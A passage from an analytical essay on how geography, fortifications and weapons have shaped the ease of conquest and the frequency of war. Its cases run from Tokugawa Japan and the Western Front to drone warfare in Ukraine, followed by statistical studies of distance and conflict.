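The states that could afford bastions and standing armies gained control of large territories. The political scientist John Herz argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that sovereignty had depended on this kind of protection. Stirk (2005) explains in *John H. Herz* that, in this argument, each state had a "hard shell" that made its territory impenetrable, and its legal authority over that territory depended on this shell.

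Herz found the idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who had asked which of the many German princes counted as sovereign. Leibniz answered that a prince was sovereign if he could keep order in his lands with his own troops and no superior had the right to station soldiers there. By that standard, the Italian princes with French or Spanish troops in their citadels had good reason to doubt their own sovereignty.

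Herz believed that the shell had now failed, because economic blockade, ideological penetration and air raids had cracked it and nuclear weapons bypassed it altogether. He quotes an early worry about attack from the air by Benjamin Franklin, who saw a balloon go up in Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against ten thousand men dropping from the clouds.

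By 1968 Herz thought he had been somewhat rash. The journal that published *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968) told its readers that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality", one of which was that intercontinental missiles had made foreign bases less important. But he feared that it was almost too late for this recovery, and he expected the alternative to be "genuine, raw chaos" rather than world government.

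Herz was right to retract his first argument, because it did not separate conquest from destruction. Most states have kept control of their territory since 1957, though they cannot stop nuclear missiles. The defensive shell had also never protected states on its own. Stirk points out that Herz's own account of the old state system relied on the balance of power and a sense of community among European states as well. Some states survived partly because their neighbours did not want, or did not dare, to destroy them.

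### Japan until 1853

Seas and mountains can protect a country without anyone having to build defences. But a country behind them may have been at peace because its neighbours had little reason to attack.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, expelled the Portuguese in 1639. For the next two centuries they admitted only Dutch and Chinese merchants, at Nagasaki, and kept up some trade through Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the far north. No foreign power tried to conquer Japan in that time.

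Europeans could not easily have conquered Japan, because they could send only small forces by sail from their nearest bases and Japan had a large warrior class. In 1582 Alessandro Valignano, who directed the Jesuit missions in Asia, advised the Spanish governor of the Philippines against trying. He wrote that the people were brave and always training for war, and that the country was so poor it had nothing worth taking. If he was right about the poverty, Spain would have had no reason to invade even if Japan had been defenceless.

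The shoguns spent little on this protection. They restricted the building of large ships and had no ocean-going navy. But they did not quite ignore the outside world. They made the Dutch report regularly on foreign events and ordered two nearby domains to guard Nagasaki harbour.

In 1808 the British frigate *Phaeton* sailed into Nagasaki in search of Dutch ships. Its crew seized hostages, demanded supplies and left with them. The harbour guard was far below strength and could not stop them. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay with four American warships, two of them steamers. He returned the next year with a larger squadron, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports.

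Perry did not have to conquer anything, because Edo, now Tokyo, received much of its food by sea and a blockade could have starved it. Quigley remarks that only Americans saw the episode as peaceful economic action, while the Japanese knew it was a contest of power.

Both kinds of protection had weakened by then. Steamships and heavier guns had made outsiders better able to force Japan open, and the growth of Pacific whaling, trade with China and the acquisition of California had given the United States a reason to do so. Japan's seclusion had lasted a little over two hundred years, and the shogunate fell fifteen years after Perry's arrival.

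### Free security in the United States

In *The Age of Reinterpretation* (1960), the historian C. Vann Woodward called America's long safety from invasion "free security" because it had cost the country so little. Just before the Civil War, the regular army had only about 16,000 men. Woodward attributed much of this safety to the oceans, but also noted that British taxpayers paid for the navy that policed the Atlantic.

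Quigley dates the period from about 1817 to at least 1918. He explains that Britain did not turn its navy against the Americans because the long Canadian border was undefended, so the United States could threaten Canada in return. The Pacific was safe because the states on its far shore had no significant navies.

The Atlantic did not stop Britain from attacking the United States. In August 1814 British troops landed in Maryland, marched to Washington and burned the Capitol and the White House, while the Royal Navy blockaded the coast. Britain could not easily have conquered and held so large a country, as it had learned in the War of Independence, but it could have raided American ports and cut off American trade at almost any time in the following decades. It had good reasons not to, since its cotton mills depended on the American South and Canada would have been hard to defend.

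Distance and size largely protected the United States from conquest, but its safety from raids and blockade depended on British interests. A government that understood this could not have ignored Britain. Quigley complains that Americans did not understand it and took their security for granted, like air. Even when he was teaching, he says, people denied that the British fleet had ever protected the country.

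The American government did not ignore its other rivals either. In 1823 President James Monroe warned European powers against founding new colonies in the Americas. A hostile base nearby would have removed much of the ocean's protection, as Boulding's gradient implies. When the Civil War left the United States unable to object effectively, France installed an emperor in Mexico.

A country that is hard to attack is also free to attack others. The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in the war of 1846 to 1848, and it seized the lands of Native American nations throughout the nineteenth century. Mexico and these nations were on the same continent as the United States, so the oceans did not protect them from it.

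Quigley says that the events of 1941 abruptly shook American complacency. Woodward thought that the long-range weapons of his own time, which could cross the oceans in hours or minutes, had ended free security.

### Switzerland

Mountains have protected Switzerland unevenly, although it is the usual example of a country they defend. In the 1470s Swiss pikemen destroyed the armies of Burgundy, and after a heavy defeat in Italy in 1515 the Swiss largely stopped fighting wars of conquest. In 1798 a French army overran the country within months. The next year the French fought Austrian and Russian armies there, and the Russians forced their way over the Gotthard Pass. Most Swiss towns stand on the lower ground north of the Alps, where an invader can reach them without crossing the mountains.

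In 1815 the great powers recognised Swiss neutrality and guaranteed the country's territory. Each had an interest in keeping the Alpine passes out of the others' hands, so the Swiss gained from their neighbours' rivalry as well as from the terrain.

German staff officers drew up plans to invade Switzerland in 1940. The Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, moved much of his army into fortified positions in the Alps. An invader could have taken the main cities, but the Swiss would have held the passes and could have blown up the railway tunnels that linked Germany with Italy. Germany was already sending freight through those tunnels, buying Swiss arms and selling gold to the Swiss National Bank. Germany would have lost troops in an invasion and put these benefits at risk. We therefore cannot infer from the absence of an attack how much the mountains deterred Germany.

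Switzerland's defences did not protect it from coercion. It depended on German coal, and in November 1940 it introduced a night-time blackout under German pressure, so that British bombers could no longer navigate by the lights of its towns. No army has conquered Switzerland since 1815, but its government has had to pay close attention to what its neighbours wanted.

### How long such protection has lasted

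Castles gave their owners a strong defence for about five centuries, and bastions for roughly three. Japanese seclusion lasted a little over two centuries and American free security about 125 years. Switzerland has not been conquered for more than two centuries. All these periods outlasted any single ruler, but they are very short compared with the spans that writers on space settlement consider. They are probably also longer than average, because the famous examples of protection are the ones that lasted.

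Some defences disappeared even though attackers had no new weapon. In the late ninth century Alfred, king of Wessex in southern England, set up a network of fortified settlements called burhs, where people could shelter while a field army gathered. In the 890s the network defeated a Viking attack. Within half a century it had vanished, which greatly benefited later Vikings. John France attributes such lapses to the expense, which kings could meet only with help from nobles who valued their own independence.

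Weapons that had developed slowly could overcome old defences suddenly. Guns reached Europe around 1300, and armies were using them in sieges by the 1330s. For more than a century after that, it was still reasonable to think strong walls were safe. Then gunmakers lengthened the barrels and put the guns on wheeled carriages, and Mordano fell in a day. Japan had 45 years between the arrivals of the *Phaeton* and Perry, and for part of that time it ordered its coastal domains to drive foreign ships away by force. It dropped that order in 1842, after Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War showed what a modern fleet could do.

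In Europe the defence recovered, but too late for the Byzantine Empire. The first mature bastion fortresses appeared in Italy in the early sixteenth century, at least fifty years after the fall of Constantinople ended the empire.

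## Wars in which armies could not advance, from 1914 to Ukraine

Strong defence is not enough to bring peace, as the First World War showed. By the end of 1914 the German army faced the French, British and Belgian armies along a line of trenches from the North Sea to Switzerland. Both sides kept attacking, though no attack moved the line by much more than ten kilometres until March 1918.

### The Western Front

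The British and French offensive on the river Somme, in northern France, lasted from July to November 1916. The British army lost more than 57,000 men on the first day, over 19,000 of them dead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, calculates in *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* that the attackers advanced an average of 80 metres a day. They gained about 11 kilometres in all and suffered more than 600,000 casualties, or some 55 men killed, wounded or missing for every metre. The Germans lost at least 400,000 men stopping them, so even a successful defence was ruinous.

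Attackers could often capture the front trench but rarely get much further. Their long bombardment had warned the defenders where to expect them and churned up the ground that the attackers' own guns and supplies now had to cross. The infantry went forward on foot and often lost touch with its artillery. Meanwhile the defenders brought up reserves by train and dug a new line behind the old one.

The deadlock gave governments little reason to stop fighting, because it preserved an unequal position. Germany held nearly all of Belgium and much of France's coal and steel industry, and machine guns protected these conquests as well as Paris. If France had accepted the deadlock, it would have left the conquests in German hands.

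Each side also looked for ways to hurt the other without crossing the trenches. The British navy blockaded Germany, where hunger contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths. German submarines sank merchant ships to try to starve Britain.

### What leaders expected in 1914

The governments of 1914 may not have known how strong defence was. Van Evera argues that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects as conquest actually being easy, because states act on what they believe. He thinks such mistakes are common, and that beliefs about the balance between offence and defence have affected the risk of war even more than the balance itself.

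The political scientist Jack Snyder made a similar case about 1914 and traced the mistake to the generals. He argued that general staffs preferred plans of attack because these let them keep the initiative and justified large armies.

On this view, the belief that attackers had the advantage made the crisis of July 1914 much more dangerous. German planners hoped to defeat France within about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation seemed to reduce their chances. Russia was also expanding its army and railways, and some German generals wanted to fight before it finished. Both reasons for fighting early would have made little sense if the Germans had expected France to hold out for four years, as it did.

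The political scientist Keir Lieber disputes this account in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders understood modern weapons and expected a long and bloody war. In his view, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, and they chose war because they wanted to dominate Europe, not because they feared that their enemies would move first. Snyder and Lieber continued the debate in the same journal in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

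Lieber's evidence is about Germany, and some commanders elsewhere plainly overrated attack. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, many of them in charges across open ground.

Lieber argues that German leaders in 1914 knew how destructive war would be and accepted this because they hoped to dominate Europe. If he is right, a state may attack its neighbour even when it understands how strong the defence is.

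Lieber's account also weakens the evidence for offence-defence theory in general. *The New History of World War I* points out that scholars drew the theory's main ideas largely from this war and have often used the same war to test them. The theory's fit with that war is therefore only weak support for it.

There is even an argument that strong defence encourages war. Van Evera discusses a 1995 paper in which fellow political scientist James Fearon reasoned that governments should be more careful when conquest is easy, because whoever starts a war then risks total defeat. By the same logic, they should be less careful when defence is strong, because an aggressor whose attack fails can still survive. Van Evera finds the reasoning sound but knows of very few policymakers who argued that way.

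### The Maginot Line

After the war France relied on defence. In the 1930s it built the Maginot Line, a chain of concrete forts with steel gun turrets and underground tunnels, along its border with Germany. Germany had far more men of military age, and the forts let France hold the border with fewer troops. The strongest forts did not continue along the Belgian border. France planned to meet an attack from that direction with a mobile army inside Belgium.

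On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands, and the best French and British divisions moved north to meet it. Meanwhile, most of Germany's tanks drove through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders had expected to delay a large force for much longer. The Germans crossed the river Meuse near Sedan, beyond the main forts, on 13 May. A week later they reached the Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

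The Germans captured some of the smaller forts, and in June they broke through weaker stretches of the line as the troops supporting the forts withdrew. The largest forts were still holding out at the armistice and surrendered on French orders. Charles V had similarly gone round Francis I's bastions four centuries earlier.

Defence worked much better on France's other threatened border that month. Italy attacked across the Alps with a far larger army than the French had there, but after several days it had taken little more than some mountain villages and the seaside town of Menton.

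### The same weapons with different results

Tanks alone cannot explain the German victory, because France had about as many as Germany did. The French spread many of theirs among the infantry, while the Germans massed most of theirs, gave them radios and supported them from the air. The French high command had also sent its main reserve north, so little stood behind the Meuse to stop a breakthrough.

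Attackers had also regained the ability to advance in 1918, although machine guns and artillery had changed little since 1916. In March the Germans replaced week-long bombardments with a sudden one lasting a few hours, then sent small groups of infantry around the strongpoints. The British defences were thinly held and partly unfinished. The Germans advanced up to 60 kilometres in about two weeks.

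Drawing on a century of such cases, the American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that how armies use technology often affects the outcome more than changes in the technology itself.

According to Biddle's *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, an attacker can break through only if the defender's troops are too close to the front, badly prepared, short of supplies or unwilling to fight. A deep defence avoids the first of these weaknesses by putting few troops in the front positions, with further lines miles behind them and reserves ready to counterattack. Attackers who get through the first line grow tired and move beyond the range of their own guns, and then they meet fresh troops.

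Biddle applies this to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 Ukraine drove back overstretched Russian forces around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson. By late spring 2023 Russia had built deep defences, and Ukraine's next offensive largely failed. Neither side's weapons had changed enough to explain the difference.

If Biddle is right, nobody can work out the offence-defence balance from a list of weapons. A country that wants to ignore its neighbours would have to keep its army well trained, well placed and willing to fight for as long as the neighbours exist. It would also have to hope that none of them discovers a better way of attacking with weapons everyone already has.

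### The front in Ukraine

Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres of Ukraine in less than five weeks in early 2022, and by November Ukraine had retaken about 75,000. Since then the front has moved far more slowly. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* estimates that Russia took about 3,600 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,800 in 2025, together less than 1.5 per cent of the country.

The figures for 2026 are in dispute. Ukraine's army chief says Russia took about 1,700 square kilometres of Ukraine, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026). For November, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres, but Kostenko (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site DSnews, reports a count in which Ukraine gained 88. Even the highest of these figures is far below those for 2022.

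CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, which uses data up to June 2026, finds that in the main recent offensives Russian troops advanced about 50 metres a day towards Kostiantynivka, 70 towards Pokrovsk and 90 towards Sloviansk. These speeds are close to those of the Somme. The advance on Pokrovsk covered 50 kilometres in almost two years. In the opening weeks of the invasion, Russian columns had covered between 3,000 and more than 7,000 metres a day.

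Mines and fortifications account for part of the slowdown, but drones have made the defence much deeper. Cheap camera drones watch the front day and night, using thermal cameras to detect body heat in the dark. When one spots a soldier or a vehicle, an operator miles away can fly a second drone carrying explosives into the target. An army that gathers for a large attack therefore comes under fire before the attack starts.

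Soldiers call the area under drone watch the kill zone. CSIS estimates that it is 20 to 40 kilometres wide. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gives a wider estimate of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on either side of the front line. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that a group of soldiers there took four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. By some estimates, drones cause more than 90 per cent of Russian casualties.

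Drones have also reduced the number of soldiers needed to hold a front. According to NPR, Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places. They live underground in groups of two to four and mainly report what they see to drone crews behind them. In the simple model of land invasion described earlier, small armies on a long border leave gaps that an invader can use. Ukraine leaves such gaps between its soldiers but covers the gaps with drones. It expects to make 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia expects to make more than 7 million.

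Russia responded by sending a few men at a time to slip between Ukrainian positions. This avoids the heavy losses of a massed assault, but drones still kill many of the men on the way, and the method seldom takes more than small pockets of ground. In an Al Jazeera report that the Dominican Republic Post reprinted on 4 December 2026, the retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets says that even this method has begun to fail, as Ukrainian troops get better at finding infiltrators.

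The same report gives Ukraine's estimate that Russia had a record 68,104 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November. Russia's net gain was less than 20 square kilometres, which works out to more than 3,400 casualties per square kilometre. But Russian troops entered or infiltrated 232 square kilometres during the month, while Ukraine cleared 214. Using the 232 square kilometres instead, the figure works out to nearly 300 casualties per square kilometre. Ukraine has an interest in a high estimate, and CSIS put Russian casualties in the first half of the year at between 30,000 and 34,000 a month.

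Drones probably matter more now than Biddle's emphasis on tactics suggests. Trenches in the world wars needed large garrisons, whereas in Ukraine a handful of men can hold a mile. But drones do not make a front impenetrable. In August 2024 Ukraine made a surprise attack on a thinly held part of the Russian border near Kursk and, by its own count, took more than 1,000 square kilometres in about two weeks.

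Drones can also help the attacker. Russia's Rubikon unit hunts Ukrainian drone crews and cuts their supply lines. A side that put enough of the other's crews out of action could start moving troops again. Ukraine has used its own drones to strike Russian supplies behind the front. In April and May 2026 it gained about 400 square kilometres more than it lost.

### Why the fighting continues

CSIS concludes that the war heavily favours the defender, and that Russia keeps fighting because President Vladimir Putin is willing to accept the losses. Putin has written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. He wants to bring Ukraine back under Russian control, so the territory is worth far more to him than its farms and mines. CSIS estimates that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including between 400,000 and 450,000 dead. Russia was recruiting roughly 27,000 men a month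 and probably losing more than that.

Russia's failure has not put it in danger of conquest, which fits Fearon's argument. The defender's advantage also protects the land Russia has already taken, about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it seized in 2014. Ukraine would have to attack through a kill zone to retake that land. CSIS thinks Ukraine's best hope may be a stalemate that leads to a ceasefire or a peace agreement. By its count, 30 per cent of wars between states since 1945 have ended with a ceasefire, 21 per cent with a battlefield victory and 16 per cent with a peace agreement.

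### Strikes far behind the front

While the armies have barely moved, long-range attacks have grown quickly. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down an average of 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of 2026 and more than 500 a day in November, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). It claimed 1,441 on one November night. The ministry has reasons to exaggerate, and it does not publish the number of drones that get through.

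Some Ukrainian weapons clearly reach targets deep inside Russia. CSIS lists strikes on Moscow, St Petersburg and Ukrainka Air Base, which is more than 6,000 kilometres from Kyiv. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) finds that nearly half of that month's recorded attacks hit the oil and gas industry and affected about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. The loss of output was smaller, because a damaged refinery may keep running or soon restart. A year earlier, industry experts quoted in Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 3, 2025* (2025) estimated that 10 per cent of capacity had been lost.

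Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine by night in November, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). Ukraine stopped 82 per cent of them, but more than 1,100 got through. If Russia doubled its launches, Ukraine would have to stop 91 per cent to keep that number from rising.

The cost of stopping a drone depends on the weapon used. Published estimates for the Shahed, the propeller-driven drone Russia has used most, range from about $20,000 to $50,000. A PAC-3 interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. At $35,000 per drone, a defender relying on Patriots would spend more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Ukraine instead uses machine guns, electronic jamming and small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and one in three hits, each Shahed costs $9,000 to bring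 down, about a quarter of its price.

Russia has responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder for slow interceptors to catch. Between 22 and 28 November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91 per cent of the others, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). In early December the army chief said Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

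Ukraine depends largely on its scarce Patriots to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive much faster than any drone. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 from September to November, which at a rate of 8% implies that Russia fired more than 300.

In early December, Russian drones and missiles hit bridges over the river Dnipro in Kyiv and stopped transport between the two halves of the city for several hours. By January 2026, earlier attacks had left Ukraine's power system able to meet only 60 per cent of demand.

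Cheap engines, cameras and guidance have made conquest harder and destruction easier. An invader has to get soldiers across the kill zone alive, then supply them for as long as it wants to keep the ground. A long-range drone only has to reach its target, so an attacker can lose four out of five and still burn a refinery.

This has not yet given either side much power to coerce the other. CSIS judges that Ukraine's strikes have caused fuel shortages and disrupted supplies without crippling Russia's ability to fight, and it sees no sign that Ukraine is about to collapse. But in May 2026 Putin scaled back Russia's annual military parade, partly because he feared Ukrainian strikes, although the Ukrainian army was hundreds of kilometres from Moscow.

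## Statistical studies of distance, ease of conquest and war

Famous wars may not be typical, so political scientists have also looked for patterns in lists of every war between states over long periods. The clearest pattern is that most wars are fought between states that are close together. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) cites a standard list of 67 wars since 1815. In 59 of them, the opponents shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them.

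Few pairs of states are neighbours, so the difference in risk is much larger than 59 to 8. If one pair in ten were neighbours, neighbouring pairs would have gone to war about 66 times as often as distant ones.

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) compared seven possible causes of war across all pairs of states (dyads) from 1816 to 1965. Being neighbours mattered most, followed in order by having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy, lacking democracy, being fairly equal in strength, and including a major power.

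Later studies mostly agree that neighbouring states are more likely to come into conflict. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, tabulates twelve studies published between 1993 and 2002. Of the eleven that took account of whether states were neighbours, ten found this effect. Four included a measure of distance, and three of those found that the risk fell as distance grew. Several of the studies share authors and much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. Most also study militarised disputes, which include threats and minor clashes, and Bremer found that disputes and wars can have different causes.

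The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In 1993 Bremer added to his original equation a measure of whether a single leading power dominated the world at the time. Democracy then had a larger effect on war than distance did, although democracy had ranked fourth in his final analysis the year before. Ray complains that researchers put so many factors into one equation that nobody can tell which of them changed the result.

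Bremer found fewer wars between states when one was overwhelmingly stronger than when they were evenly matched. This fits poorly with Boulding's model, which predicts the most danger when a weak state is beside a strong one. The low rate of war may partly reflect successful coercion, in which the weaker state gave way without fighting. In 1854, for example, Japan opened its ports to Commodore Perry without a war, so a list of wars counts Japan and the United States as at peace that year.

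### Unable to fight, or nothing to fight about

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war with each other, presumably because they hardly interact. But neither could get an army to the other, so their peace does not show whether distance prevents war by keeping armies away or by leaving states with nothing to quarrel about.

Rendall mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have made it hard for South American countries to attack one another and have also deprived them of reasons to do so. When one barrier has both effects, researchers cannot separate them by counting the wars on either side of it.

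Whether distant powers can ignore one another depends partly on why they are at peace. If they could reach each other but have no quarrel, they are safe only until a quarrel arises.

Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, partly answer this by studying only states that already had a militarised dispute. They sorted the disputes by whether a state wanted to change who held some territory, another government's policy, or the government itself. Disputes over territory were generally the most likely to lead to war. Neighbours have more territory to dispute than other states do, so some of the extra risk of war between them probably comes from what they want.

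But the ability to reach distant land can also create disputes, because a state has little use for a claim to land it can never get to. Britain and Argentina went to war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie about 500 kilometres from Argentina and nearly 13,000 from Britain. They had this dispute only because British ships had been able to reach the South Atlantic long before.

Another approach is to see whether distant wars became more common as travel became cheaper, as they should have if distance had kept the peace by keeping armies away. According to Fearon, European states did fight far more wars outside Europe between the sixteenth century and 1900. He expects that such wars then became rarer, although transport kept improving. He also mentions an unpublished study by Charles Gochman, which found that neighbours fought a larger share of all wars after 1870 than between 1815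 and 1869, although steamships and railways should have had the opposite effect. This may be because many weak states had been added to the list of states by then, and weak states can seldom fight anyone except a neighbour.

Distant states therefore seem to fight less partly because they have more difficulty reaching each other, but none of these studies can show how much of the difference this explains.

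### Does easier conquest bring more war?

Distance is easy to measure, but a researcher testing whether war is more common when conquest is easy must first judge when it was easy. Van Evera did this for Europe by considering weapons, army organisation, geography, domestic politics, alliances, and the readiness of outside powers such as Britain to resist an aggressor. He separately judged how easy leaders believed conquest was.

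| Period | Weapons and armies favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders believed it favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
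| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the real offence-defence balance and very closely with beliefs about it. But the real and perceived balances differ in only one row of his table, 1890 to 1918, which includes the First World War, the case that inspired much of the theory. If Lieber is right that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, even that difference is doubtful.

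Van Evera calls his ratings "author's estimates" and his data "rather sketchy", though he thinks other data would have to be very different to reverse the result. He compared only eight periods, and he knew how much war there had been in each when he rated its offence-defence balance.

Van Evera finds the same pattern in ancient China. Before about 550 BCE, defenders had the advantage among its many feudal states. Then conscripted infantry replaced chariots, and the two largest states raised armies of more than a million men. An invader could leave part of such an army to besiege the border forts and march the rest past them. Better siege engines also made the forts easier to take. Wars became more frequent and diplomacy more savage.

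Statistical tests have produced conflicting results. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquest*, studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and rated technology as favouring offence, defence or deterrence. The ratings were a statistically significant predictor of both attack and conquest. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, instead modelled the number of wars and militarised disputes across the whole international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the claims that shifts in the offence-defence balance have an important effect on those numbers and that the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do.

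These studies may conflict less than they seem to. Adams looked at powerful states and treated deterrence as a separate category. A worldwide total combines pairs of states in very different positions. A new kind of tank, for example, doesn't change the balance between two countries separated by an ocean. But if the balance had as large and general an effect as Van Evera believes, that effect should have appeared in the worldwide total too.

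### Why stronger offence might mean fewer wars

Fearon compared two periods and found that great powers fought each other more often in the one when defence seems to have been stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. He infers that defence was stronger between 1648 and 1789, when wars were long and mostly consisted of sieges, than between 1815 and 1913, when they were short and a battle or two often decided them. There were 20 wars between great powers in the 142 years of the earlier period, and only 4 in the 99 years of the later one. The average war involving a great power also killed more of the great powers' soldiers in the earlier period, 152,000 against 39,000.

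Fearon explains this by arguing that strong defence makes war a safer gamble for whoever starts it. Suppose two states are dividing a region, and each fears losing its last province more than it desires an extra one. He represents this by valuing a share of the region at its square root. If each side has an equal chance of winning, and war gives the winner everything and the loser nothing, war is worth ½ to each. A guaranteed quarter of the region is worth the same, since the square root of ¼ is ½. Both states therefore prefer peace under any division that gives each more than a quarter.

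If defence is stronger, so that victory, defeat and an even split are equally likely, war is worth about 0.57, the same as a guaranteed 32 per cent of the region. Each state will then insist on at least 32 per cent, which leaves fewer divisions that both would accept. Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often as a result.

Some historical evidence supports this. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost his throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study which found that, from 1815 to 1975, 44 per cent of governments that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years. Great powers also seem to have chosen their wars more carefully in the nineteenth century, when those that started wars won 74 per cent of them, compared with slightly more than half before 1800. Stronger offence could also explain that increase, because it makes attacks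 succeed more often.

Comparing two periods cannot settle the question, because much else changed between them. Fearon points out that after the French Revolution, kings had to justify their wars to their subjects. He also takes seriously the historian Paul Schroeder's argument that the peace settlement of 1815 resolved many old quarrels.

The evidence from individual states is just as divided. Van Evera notes that Germany, with poor natural borders, started more major European wars than any other state, while Britain and the United States joined several and started none. Fearon counts all wars between 1815 and 1980, including those outside Europe. France fought 22, Britain and Russia 19 each, and Germany fewer than half as many as any of them. Britain could fight for its empire with little fear of being invaded at home.

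### Measuring the balance

Van Evera and Fearon disagree about war partly because they disagree about weapons and armies. Van Evera thinks defence was strong after 1815 because governments gave up Napoleon's mass armies. Fearon replies that governments still knew how to raise such armies. A state that raises a mass army while all others keep small ones has a very large advantage in attack.

Railways pose the same problem. Van Evera says they helped the defence in the 1860s, but the historian Evan Luard, whom Fearon quotes, attributes the quick victories of the period partly to them.

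Tanks supposedly gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s. Four decades later, analysts looked at the tanks lined up on either side of the German border and decided that defence was stronger. Fearon suggests that the judgement about the 1930s confuses the balance between attack and defence with Germany's lead over other countries in using tanks. If Germany would have used its tanks just as well when attacked, the tanks made Germany stronger without making attack easier than defence.

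Combining many such judgements into a single figure is harder still. For Europe in 1870, it would mean weighing railways against breech-loading rifles, then averaging the answer over countries with different borders. Fearon thinks this is virtually impossible and proposes to judge the balance from the wars themselves, taking long wars with little movement as a sign of strong defence and short wars with large conquests as a sign of strong offence.

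His method avoids arguments about particular weapons, but it requires data from decades of wars and can be applied only after they have been fought. It can be used to predict how often wars happen, as Fearon does, but not whether attackers will win, because it measures their victories. It also cannot easily distinguish a strong defence from two evenly matched armies, or from governments that want only a border town.

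Death counts are also a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, an essay from a debate about whether AI could overpower humanity, points out that strong offence should lead to more wars and strong defence to longer ones. Either could raise the number of deaths. The essay adds that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents and usually to a piece of territory, so a worldwide death rate cannot measure it.

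### The stopping power of water

Some scholars doubt that the balance between offence and defence matters at all. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and so always seek more power. In their view, a state can use almost any weapon to attack, and an aggressor will try to look harmless until it is ready.

Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict*, accepts much of this but argues that offensive realists rely on the offence-defence balance without admitting it. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, argues that oceans prevent even the strongest power from dominating other regions, which he calls "the stopping power of water". Troops are vulnerable in their ships while crossing a sea, and they land a few at a time against an army that is already there.

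The cheap transport across the Pacific that Wohlstetter described is no exception, since it relied on friendly ports. The Allies invaded German-held France in 1944 from Britain, roughly 100 miles across the Channel, rather than from America.

Blagden argues that rivalry has many causes, and that the balance between offence and defence helps determine which rivalries become wars. Even a greedy government will attack only if it thinks it can get what it wants with losses it will accept. Strong defence can therefore deter a state that would like to conquer its neighbours, which mutual irrelevance requires. But Blagden does not think strong defence lets states prove their good intentions by the weapons they buy, as Jervis hoped it would.

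Blagden supports the argument by re-examining theories rather than counting wars, partly because actual wars are a biased sample. Each one began because at least one government thought fighting was worth the risk. If a defence were so strong that nobody ever attacked it, there would be no wars from which to measure its strength.

### Beyond the range of the data

Fearon suggests that the standard theory could still hold if the offence-defence balance matters only at the extremes. Great distances and nuclear weapons may give defenders enough of an advantage to prevent wars, while the effects of ordinary changes in weapons are too small to detect among all the other causes of war. The strong link between distance and war and the mixed results for technology fit this explanation well.

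His own argument that strong defence encourages war should also lose its force when defence is extremely strong. An eighteenth-century king could attack in the hope of gaining a town, knowing he would probably keep his throne if he failed. If he had no chance of gaining even the town, he would no longer have that reason to attack.

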